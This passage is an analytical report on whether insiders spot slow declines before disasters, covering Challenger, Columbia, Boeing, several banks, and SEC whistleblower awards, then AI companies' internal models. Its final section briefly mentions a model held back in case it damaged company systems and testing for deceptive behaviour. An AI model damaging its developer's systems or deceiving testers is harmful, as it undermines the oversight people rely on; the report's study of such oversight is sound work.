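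Better evidence was available that night, but nobody had put it together. The participants compared temperatures only for the flights whose rings showed damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The joint was at 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger launched. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights out of 24 would include all four at 63°F or below is about 1 in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but a table of the 24 flights would have given Boisjoly the number that the others wanted.

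### Normalization of deviance, and the engineers who objected

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used Challenger to develop the idea of normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to treat a departure from its standards as normal. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* popularized the term, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In her account, the engineers followed NASA's rules. When hot gas damaged an O-ring, they analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it tolerable and recorded that reason through formal procedures. The shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their analysis, which they then used as the starting point for judging the next case of damage.

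Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why years of damage didn't cause alarm. A damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage was far worse than usual but happened in circumstances nobody expected to recur. For example, Thiokol attributed the damage during the cold flight of January 1985 partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually erosion became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted.

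She also describes "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation hide how serious a problem is from the people who oversee it, without anyone trying to conceal it. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol and Marshall produced an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. In July 1985 Mulloy formally made the O-ring damage a constraint on launches, then waived it before each of the next six flights. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew the constraint existed.

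It seems that the people who worked on the boosters knew the problem's history, but some of those with the power to stop the launches did not. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the commission that if he had known in 1982 that the backup ring was unreliable, he would have insisted on a new design. The testimony doesn't fully support Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history.

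The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard a little. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, disagrees because the participants sincerely believed their analysis had shown it was safe to fly. This matters for whistleblowing because people who knowingly take a risk learn nothing new from a warning, but people who are honestly mistaken could change their minds if it comes with evidence they accept.

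Ray and Boisjoly are an obvious problem for Vaughan's account, because they saw the danger and their managers overruled them. A group has not fully normalised a danger if several of its experts object to it. Boisjoly's case is less clear, though. He told the commission that test results for the first fraction of a second after ignition were his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". His July memo asked for a team, not for NASA to ground the shuttle, and he opposed the launch because it lay outside the range that he and his colleagues had come to accept.

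The objection is stronger for Ray, who rejected the joint after the first test and was still disputing Thiokol's measurements in 1984. Normalization explains well why most of Ray's colleagues found his position extreme and why Boisjoly's warning came so late, but not why Lund reversed a recommendation that his engineers had just made and still supported. Pressure from an important customer and managers' authority over engineers are more plausible reasons for that reversal. In *System Effects*, Vaughan herself faults the commission for not discussing how NASA's hierarchy stifled engineers.

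### Columbia: a danger that everyone could see

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Under the design rules, the tank was not supposed to shed foam, but on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged about 300 of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles.

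From then on, NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance job. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. The foam that doomed Columbia came from a ramp on the left side of the tank, and that ramp lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which pictures exist. A problem this rare easily produces the false reassurance that Vaughan describes. If the chance is 10% on each flight, the ramp has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of losing no foam for ten flights in a row, even if nobody fixes anything.

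In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. NASA's managers ordered a study of the cause but let the flights continue, and Columbia launched before the study was due. The problem was hard to miss, yet the board found that NASA's safety staff had not spoken up about it. After Challenger, the presidential commission had called for a central safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director and were funded by the activities they were supposed to check.

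Engineers did speak up once the foam had hit Columbia's wing. They saw the strike on film a day after launch and asked for satellite or ground-based pictures of the damage. Managers did not think foam could plausibly do serious harm to the wing, and they did not get the pictures or plan for the possibility that they were wrong. Flight controllers told the crew that there was "no safety of flight issue". The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been risky but possible if managers had understood the damage in the first days.

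The warning came about two weeks before the accident, after 22 years in which foam strikes had become routine. It concerned a single strike that had a date and had been filmed. Even so, the engineers had to show that the strike was dangerous before they could get the pictures that might have shown that it was. Boisjoly had faced the same problem with the resilience tests he had been trying to get since October.

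### The 737 MAX before and after its first crash

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had chosen to let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, a design decision rather than a gradual decline. At least one Boeing engineer had asked about this weakness in 2015. According to AirInsight (2020), a congressional investigation concluded that Boeing had either dealt inadequately with such internal concerns or dismissed them.

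Pressure on staff did build up slowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegates much of its checking to selected Boeing employees who act on its behalf. In 2016, two years before the first crash, Boeing surveyed these employees. Among those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) discusses the survey in its chapter on production pressure. A survey like this can detect gradual change without requiring anyone to become a whistleblower, but Boeing's managers still had to act on the answers.

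Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, complained by email to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018, nearly five months before the Lion Air crash. Boeing was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month while parts arrived late and workers did jobs out of order. Pierson wrote that staff were exhausted, that he was hesitant for the first time in his life about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft, and that the company should stop the line until it had caught up. The programme head met him but kept the line running.

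Pierson took his concerns higher only after people had died. He wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and to its board in February 2019, then turned to federal agencies, and he testified to Congress in December 2019. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the cockpit systems, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash. He alleged that managers had turned down safety features about five years earlier because of cost and pilot training. One was synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other measurements and so provides a check on faulty sensors.

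Pierson's email came before the crashes, but it didn't describe their cause. Investigators blamed the design of MCAS, the pilots' lack of information about it and the way crews and airlines responded, rather than factory workmanship. Pierson was concerned about conditions that make defects likely, and he has argued that production defects deserve more attention. A warning like this can correctly identify problems in an organisation without showing which part will fail, or when.

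### After the door plug blew out

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. Workers at Renton had removed the panel to allow a repair, and someone put it back without the four bolts that secured it. Boeing had no record of the removal. Failing to record it was a clear breach of procedure on a particular day, but it happened in the factory whose conditions Pierson had described five and a half years earlier, so his warning fits this accident better than it fits the crashes. This does not prove that he foresaw the accident, since Boeing had stopped and restarted production in the meantime.

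A panel of outside experts was already studying Boeing's safety culture under a 2020 order from Congress, and it published its findings on 26 February 2024. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that delegated employees doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation. According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024), some of them told the panel that managers had treated them differently after decisions that went against Boeing's interests, in some cases by reassigning them. Despite reforms, Boeing's structure still let managers retaliate, including through decisions about pay. Boeing's own survey had found the same fears of retaliation in 2016. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, in *Review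 Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

Tips to the FAA about Boeing rose from about one a month in 2023 to about 26 a month after the blowout. Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024) gives the FAA's count as 11 in all of 2023 and 126 from 5 January to the end of May 2024. These figures leave out reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a separate confidential scheme for pilots and other aviation staff.

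Boeing's internal channel, Speak Up, followed a similar course. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) records over 500% more submissions in the first two months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. An executive said that those two months had brought as many as all of 2023, according to SupplyChainBrain (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the increase for the full year at 220%. Boeing published only percentages, but if employees filed 100 reports in 2023, they filed about 100 in January and February 2024 and another 220 or so over the next ten months. The monthly rate would then have risen from about eight to 50 before falling to about 22.

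Defects in Boeing's factories can't have become 26 times as common over the New Year's holiday, so most of the rise must have come from employees becoming more willing to report, either because they now judged old problems more serious or because they thought someone would listen. Boeing was also asking for reports and described the increase as a sign of a healthier culture. The counts don't show how many tips concerned problems employees had noticed years earlier, or how many proved correct. If even a modest share described older problems, most of what staff knew had not reached the regulator before the accident.

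In April 2024, Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, publicly alleged that workers were forcing together sections of the 787's fuselage with small gaps between them, and that the strain could cause the aircraft to break apart after many years of flying. He said that he had raised this internally for years and that managers had moved him to another programme. Boeing defended the fuselage (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing fights off fresh whistleblower allegations*), and its engineers pointed to a test airframe that had gone through 165,000 simulated flights without fatigue. The FAA opened an investigation. No 787 has broken up in this way, but outsiders can't tell from that whether Salehpour's report is a real early warning or a false alarm.

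His allegations prompted an inquiry by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff heard from other Boeing employees about mishandled defective parts. The subcommittee (2024) concluded in June that Boeing had done too little to address the root causes of employees' concerns or to deter retaliation.

Greater willingness to report problems also helps only if the agency receiving the reports can use them. The FAA received 728 whistleblower complaints from 2020 to 2023 and dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding, according to a *Seattle Times* analysis summarised by Whistleblower Network News (2024). Only about 62 of the 728 (8.5%) led to a finding that someone had broken a rule (FLYING, *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*). The FAA disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more than the newspaper claimed (AVweb, *Report Finds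 FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*).

The agency could dismiss allegations that contained too little information or repeated earlier ones. Both rules make sense for finding violations, but they work badly for detecting slow change. An employee who sees one part of a decline will usually have little information. If ten employees report the same decline, nine of the reports will look like repeats, even though the number of people who noticed it is itself evidence. A finding that nobody broke a rule also doesn't show that the practice was safe.

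The FAA has also taken action over pressure on delegated staff. In September 2025 it proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, a period that includes the weeks before and after the blowout. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to sign off a 737 MAX that the colleague had decided did not meet the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. In this case the colleague did refuse.

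### Noticing, speaking and being heard

In the Challenger and 737 MAX cases, experts who worked directly on the problem spoke up between a few months and eight years before the accident. The larger workforce reported mostly afterwards. Boeing's experience suggests that an accident makes a problem feel worth reporting more than it reveals the problem, and reports prompted this way are a poor basis for early warning.

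People at NASA noticed the damage. Technicians measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch, and foam damage was on the repair list after every flight. The original rule against shedding foam also stayed on paper. NASA's engineers and managers knew both the standard and how far the shuttle fell short of it, and they explained why the shortfall was acceptable. The shuttle cases are therefore better evidence than the penny-jar experiments that people can accept gradual decline with full information. However, they come from a single agency that had strong reasons to keep flying, and people who missed a slow decline would have left no memos for investigators to find.

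Fear of speaking up was a problem mainly at Boeing, where engineers with delegated authority worried about the consequences. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol raised concerns repeatedly, but only within their own chain of command, and their complaints got no further than the managers responsible for the schedule. Those who received complaints usually responded with a meeting, a task force or a study, but let the work continue in the meantime. An employee who reports a slowly developing problem may find this harder to fight than a refusal, because her complaint has been heard but the work has not stopped.

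| Case | What changed slowly | Who spoke first, and to whom | Time before the accident | What the receiver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Accepted O-ring damage rose from none to a predicted 0.090 inches | Ray, to superiors at Marshall (1977); Boisjoly, to Thiokol's vice president (1985) | 8 years; 6 months | Left Ray's later memos unanswered; formed a task force for Boisjoly but kept flying |
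| Columbia, 2003 | Foam strikes went from forbidden to routine | Engineers, to shuttle managers, after the foam hit the wing | About 2 weeks | Did not obtain pictures of the damage |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | Pressure on factory workers and delegated engineers | Delegated engineers, in Boeing's survey (2016); Pierson, to the head of the 737 programme (2018) | 2 years; nearly 5 months | Kept the production line running |
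| Door plug, 2024 | Factory conditions and trust in reporting | Pierson (2018); 11 tips about Boeing to the FAA in 2023, then 126 in five months | 5½ years; most tips came afterwards | The FAA accepted all 53 of its expert panel's recommendations, after the accident |

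## What did insiders do in finance as standards slipped?

A bank can ruin itself without breaking any law, for example by lending faster than it can check its borrowers. It can also cheat, by opening accounts that customers never asked for or by hiding debts from investors. An employee who finds a forged application can name the law it breaks, but one who watches lending standards fall may only be able to say that the bank is taking too much risk, which managers at a profitable bank can easily dismiss as opinion.

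Insiders at Citigroup and HBOS warned about slowly declining standards before the 2008 financial crisis. At Lehman Brothers an executive questioned the firm's accounting, and at Wells Fargo years of sales pressure led staff to open fake customer accounts. Like the aerospace warnings, these cases are famous because something went wrong afterwards.

### Citigroup's defective mortgages

Richard Bowen was a chief underwriter in Citigroup's consumer lending business, which bought home loans from other lenders and resold many of them to investors. In mid-2006 he found that over 60% of the loans his group bought and sold were defective, meaning they did not meet Citigroup's own rules or lacked required documents. In 2007 the share passed 80%, according to The American Prospect.

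Bowen could express the decline at Citigroup as a percentage because the bank's written rules gave him a fixed standard, whereas NASA's engineers kept revising how much O-ring damage they would accept. His figures begin when most of the loans were already defective, so they don't show when the decline started or whether anyone noticed it early.

Bowen first complained to managers in his own part of the bank. He sent them weekly messages, CBS News reported, and objected to particular pools of loans that Citigroup was about to buy. According to Columbia Journalism Review, an executive above him overruled his underwriters when they rejected loans. On 3 November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary and then one of Citigroup's most senior figures, and three other members of corporate management. In his *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), he said he had warned them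 of "possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by officers from outside the consumer lending group.

Citigroup reassigned Bowen. A year after the email, and more than two years after his first warnings, the US government had to rescue the bank. According to EdgeProp, its credit losses and writedowns came to more than $100 billion, which other executives blamed on unexpected economic events. Bowen's loans can account for only part of that sum. In April 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to study the causes of the crisis, that he didn't know whether any executive had acted on his warnings.

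This may not have been only a slow decline. Buying loans that fail the bank's own checks is imprudent, but reselling them as loans that passed means making a false statement to the buyer. William Black, a former bank regulator, describes these sales as fraud in *The Lessons Richard Bowen's FCIC Testimony Should Have Taught the Nation* (2015). The 80% figure could support a complaint about imprudent buying or one about false statements. Bowen's November email, as he described it, was mostly about weak controls and hidden losses, which senior managers could treat as a business problem to sort out later. An allegation that the bank was deceiving investors might have been harder to set aside, but Bowen would have needed to show what Citigroup had told the buyers.

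### "Going too fast" at HBOS

HBOS was a large British bank formed from the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland. Paul Moore, a barrister, was its head of regulatory risk from 2002 to 2005, according to The Independent. He monitored whether managers complied with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and reported to the bank's chief financial officer.

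Moore later told a committee of MPs that he had warned the board to slow down because the bank was "going too fast" and its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He compared his job to trying to slow down an oil tanker from a rowing boat. He also said the chief financial officer had prevented the minutes from recording his warning properly, according to extracts published by the journalist Ian Fraser.

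Moore lost his job in 2005 and blamed the chief executive, Sir James Crosby. In the autumn of 2008, Lloyds took over HBOS in an emergency rescue, and the merged group received £17 billion of public money. After Moore's account became public in February 2009, Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from the regulator, as *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reported.

HBOS's former chairman, Lord Stevenson, and its former chief executive, Andy Hornby, denied Moore's claims before the MPs, according to Property Week. KPMG, the bank's own auditor, had examined his allegations and concluded that he lost his job because of personality clashes. Moore told MPs that he had expected this, according to a news report saved by News Sniffer.

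The Independent reported that KPMG had found no "smoking gun". A bank can grow too fast without leaving a forged document or an illegal instruction for an investigator to find. A lender that expands by 20% a year doubles in size in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). Whether that is reckless depends on how well it checks its borrowers and how it funds the loans. Meanwhile, each year's accounts may look like a success.

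The FSA also had reasons for concern before Moore fell out with HBOS. Its routine reviews of the bank had raised more red flags than normal, and in 2004 it asked the bank to set aside more capital against its risks. Moore's complaint matched what the regulator already suspected, and another warning could add little unless it gave the FSA a reason to do more than ask for extra capital.

Directors also hear such warnings often, because risk managers are paid to urge caution. Suppose, in an invented example, risk managers at 40 of 100 banks tell their boards to slow down, and five banks later fail, four of them after a warning. The warnings would have preceded 80% of the failures, but only one in ten warned banks would have failed. A board that wanted to act on Moore's advice would have needed to know how HBOS differed from the other 39 warned banks. Bowen's percentages come closer to that kind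 of information than Moore's remark about speed.

### Matthew Lee's letter at Lehman Brothers

Matthew Lee was a senior vice president responsible for balance sheets at Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank where he had worked for 14 years. On 16 May 2008 he wrote to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and others that Lehman's books contained tens of billions of dollars of balances that the firm could not substantiate and that might or might not be bad, according to International Business Times' *Lehman exec letter warned on misleading investors*. He thought the way the firm reported its assets could mislead the public and government agencies.

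Lehman's internal audit department investigated with Ernst & Young, the outside auditor. On 12 June Lee told Ernst & Young about a practice called Repo 105, which Lehman had used for $50 billion of transactions in the second quarter. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention it, according to TaxGuru, a website that cites the report of Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court. According to Accountancy Age's *Lehman's whistleblower booted out after red-flagging loans*, Lee had already raised Repo 105 in the May letter.

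Lehman used Repo 105 to look less indebted on the dates it reported its balance sheet. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells assets for cash and promises to buy them back within days. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the assets stay on the bank's balance sheet. But if the assets were worth at least 105% of the cash, accounting rules let Lehman record a sale and remove them, according to Valukas, quoted in Institutional Investor.

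A bank with $500 billion of assets and $20 billion of its own capital has an assets-to-capital ratio of 25 to 1. If it moves $50 billion of assets off its books at the end of the quarter and repays debts with the cash it receives, it can report a ratio of 22.5 to 1. A few days later it can borrow again and buy the assets back. Investors who read only the quarterly reports would never see the higher ratio.

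Lehman had dismissed Lee by the end of June. The audit committee scheduled ten minutes of its 75-minute meeting on 22 July to review his letter, according to the agenda in Lehman Brothers' *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008). Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, four months after he wrote the letter. According to Newquist's *Lehman Whistleblower on Ernst & Young's Reaction to His Letter* (2010), Lee later testified that Ernst & Young had known about Repo 105 but apparently not how large the sums were. Ernst & Young defended its work and noted that its last full audit covered the year to November 2007.

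Lee's complaint led to a formal inquiry within weeks. Bowen had also asked for one but did not learn whether it happened. One likely reason Lee got an inquiry is that he questioned entries in the accounts, which auditors can check against other records. Still, four months was very little time to save a bank during a financial crisis, and the people who had just been told about the $50 billion did not tell the directors on the audit committee.

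### Wells Fargo's false accounts

The misconduct at the American bank Wells Fargo consisted of many small acts, each plainly wrong. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay regulators $185 million over sales practices that had pushed thousands of employees to open as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorisation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The pressure on employees had lasted for years.

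Some employees had reported false accounts and similar misconduct years before the settlement. In 2010, six years before it, a Wells Fargo manager told his superiors and the bank's ethics hotline that he suspected fraud by staff he supervised. In April 2017 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles some whistleblower cases, found that the bank had dismissed him after he reported the suspected fraud. It ordered the bank to rehire him and pay him about $5.4 million. Wells Fargo disagreed with the findings and asked for a hearing.

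A hotline can handle calls like his one at a time. If investigators find that a banker opened a false account, the bank dismisses the banker and closes the case. Sales targets may then push the next banker into doing the same. Somebody has to count the calls over several years to see that the culture is getting worse. In a hypothetical example, if a hotline receives 50 such calls in one month and the monthly number grows by 3% a month, the next month brings only one or two more, but after four years the hotline receives about 207 a month (50 × 1.03⁴⁸).

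Four Wells Fargo directors investigated the bank's sales scandal with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). They blamed a high-pressure sales culture and the head of retail banking, Carrie Tolstedt, who they said had ignored how systemic the problem was and obstructed the board's attempts to understand it. Her lawyers strongly disagreed, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). The board took back another $47 million of her pay and $28 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, bringing its total cuts to executives' pay to over $180 million.

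The four directors who investigated had a stake in explaining why the employees' reports had so little effect, since that question concerns how they themselves supervised the bank. According to a California State Assembly background paper, one was the chairman of the board and another chaired its risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had largely ignored the board's own central role. If she is right, they are a poor source on why the reports had so little effect.

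### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Individual cases can't show how often employees bring wrongdoing to light. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) collected alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and ended with 216 cases after dropping smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and some other groups. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought the fraud to light.

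In 34% of the cases the company had revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, and about one in eight of all 216 cases. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5% of the 152, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, 7%.

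Dyck and colleagues counted whoever set off the public scandal, not whoever knew first. For the energy company Enron, they credited a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although the press had called the executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower. They also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists. Their method would also leave out internal warnings that managers ignored, so the 17% probably understates how often staff tried to warn someone.

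We can also learn almost nothing about slow decline from this figure. Every case in the sample is an alleged fraud, and Dyck and colleagues removed cases in which the company could not have known about its coming troubles when it gave investors an optimistic outlook. A bank that grew too fast and was open about its growth would rarely appear in the sample, and a fraud that nobody discovered would not appear.

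Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many others stayed anonymous. Dyck and colleagues were more surprised that some employees talk at all than that most keep quiet, and they looked for evidence that money makes a difference.

US law allows a person who exposes fraud against the government to collect 15–30% of the money recovered. These rewards are much more likely to be available in healthcare than in most other industries, because the government pays a large share of healthcare bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the rest. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies, and healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. However, the percentages imply that there were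 only around 20 healthcare cases, and that employees exposed about eight of them. By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes–Oxley Act had any effect.

### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress extended rewards to securities law in 2010, after the banks had failed. The SEC now pays people whose tips lead to large enough penalties, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the rules. An award depends on four steps:

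1. A person voluntarily gives the SEC original information, which has to come from her own knowledge or analysis. If the SEC or certain other bodies have already asked her about the subject, the tip is not voluntary.
2. The information leads to a successful enforcement action. If it never reaches the enforcement staff or they don't use it, she gets nothing.
3. The action results in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.
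4. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If several people qualify, they share that amount.

If a company has to pay a $10 million sanction and does so, the whistleblower receives between $1 million and $3 million. If the sanction is $900,000, she receives nothing. She also receives nothing if the company has no money left to pay, which happened to one successful whistleblower in 2025.

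The SEC usually starts from the full 30% when it expects the award to be no more than $5 million (about $16.7 million collected at that rate) and nothing counts against the whistleblower. Otherwise it considers how significant her information was, how much she helped and whether she had also reported internally. It can reduce the award if she delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement.

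The table shows SEC figures compiled in the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The agency's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Enforcement actions | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 784 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 583 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 456 | about $60 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 348 | about $158 million |

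The SEC's 2026 whistleblower awards went to 65 people, up from 48 the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). One award of more than $50 million, made in April 2026, accounted for about a third of the money awarded. Most claims fail, and the SEC turned down 275 people in fiscal year 2025.

The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor guide to how many people come forward. Two people filed about 7,000 of the tips in 2023, 14,000 in 2024 and 12,000 in 2025. Excluding theirs, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024 (Carlton Fields, *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*) and about 15,000 in 2025.

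The same two people make the breakdown of tips by subject harder to interpret. In fiscal year 2025, 28% of tips concerned market manipulation, 27% fraud in the sale of investments, 11% companies' disclosures and accounts, and 7% cryptocurrencies. The largest category was about 7,600 tips, fewer than the two individuals sent. If they filed mostly under one or two headings, the breakdown could reflect their tips more than those of other whistleblowers.

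### Do awards draw reports towards provable violations?

An SEC whistleblower award is a share of the sanctions, so it doesn't depend on how much harm a warning could have prevented. If the programme had existed in 2004 and covered a bank like HBOS, reckless growth that broke no securities law would have led to no sanction, and Moore's 30% would have been zero. An employee who could prove a $5 million accounting fraud at the same bank might have collected over $1 million, even though the reckless growth was far more dangerous. Law firms make a similar point. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) warns that vague suspicions are much less likely to earn an award.

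The healthcare figures are evidence that rewards attract more reports of fraud, but they don't show that rewards kept anyone from warning about risky but legal practices. Moore spoke up with no prospect of a reward. The SEC's breakdown can't settle the question either, because whistleblowers pick from categories of violation, and someone worried about reckless but legal growth has little reason to write to the SEC.

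Rewards could still crowd out other warnings indirectly. An employee with limited time, or a lawyer working for a share of the award, will prefer a case likely to end in a sanction. A company may also design its hotline and training around the violations that could cost it money, leaving no obvious place to raise concerns about pace or staffing.

The award rules can also favour waiting when standards slip slowly. Sanctions tend to grow with the offence, so an early report may lead to a sanction below the $1 million minimum for an award. If reporting a growing fraud after six months would lead to a sanction of $800,000, and reporting it after two years to one of $5 million, an employee would earn nothing for the early report and up to $1.5 million for the late one. The SEC can cut the award for unreasonable delay, but even half of it would be more than she would get for reporting early. It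 is also hard to say when the delay began in a slow decline, because there may be no clear day on which she should have known, as there is when she finds a forged document.

Defenders of paid programmes can reply that they also expose long-running misconduct, though such misconduct does not necessarily develop gradually. The SEC gives particular weight to information about continuing violations that are harming investors. In fiscal year 2025 it paid about $2 million to someone whose tip opened an investigation into an ongoing investment fraud. Most of the well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied also reported ongoing wrongdoing.

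A slow decline often turns into a violation when a company misdescribes it. Citigroup's falling loan quality was a matter of judgement until somebody told buyers that the loans met its standards. A listed company that quietly cuts its safety checks may likewise break securities law if it assures investors that the checks are as thorough as ever. An employee who compares that assurance with the internal records can then report a specific false statement and may receive an award. Staff at AI companies can use the same route, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements.

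This works only if the company has said something false that matters to investors. It doesn't help an employee when the company says nothing about its checks or describes them so loosely that almost any level of effort fits. It may also encourage careful lawyers to keep such statements vague. Any payment comes long after the warning, because the SEC must first win its case and collect the money. In the older rewards programme, the successful lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied took five to ten years.

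## Can AI company staff see gradual capability gains before outsiders do?

The engineers at Thiokol and the risk managers at the banks warned that something was getting worse. Small improvements in each version of an AI model, by contrast, are what its makers want, and the danger depends on whether testing and safeguards keep up. Employees can give early warning of these improvements only if they see them before the public does, or see some that the public never sees.

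### Models that exist inside the company first

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them. Most of the group worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reasoned that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, so a company whose model can do some of that work will build its next model faster, and can then use that one to pull further ahead. They expected companies to release less for competitive advantage, and to keep some systems internal permanently. They acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about what companies were running internally, so this was partly a forecast.

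Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. In the model's system card, which sets out test results and risk judgements, Anthropic reported that it had first held back an early version for a 24-hour internal review, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. It had never done this before. After the announcement, only a few partners got access. In late May, Anthropic (2026) stated that its newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not go beyond what Mythos Preview could do. Anyone judging the company's progress by its latest release would have seen a weaker model than the one its staff already had.

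The growth rate gives a rough idea of how much such a lead matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, staff with a six-week lead have a model that can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the best public model can. With a six-month lead, which is how long OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it, the tasks would be about 2.8 times as long. These are averages, and a single new model can be a much bigger jump.

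### Test scores that outsiders can't check

Anthropic also has a private measure of the trend. It combines results from hundreds of benchmarks (standard tests), most of them internal, into one score per model and plots the scores over time. It then picks an earlier model as a dividing point and compares the rates of improvement before and after it. For Mythos Preview, the later rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the dividing point.

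Anthropic then had to work out why. Its safety framework sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, roughly enough to compress two years of progress into one. The company decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, partly because the researchers behind the improvement told interviewers they had made their advances without much help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but otherwise only the people who did the work can tell whether the explanation is right.

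Anthropic stopped using several of its older internal tests to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, because recent models pass nearly all of them. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic conceded that it now relies more on "subjective judgments", which in practice means its staff's impressions.

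### How much of the research AI does

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out. The table gives the main ones.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
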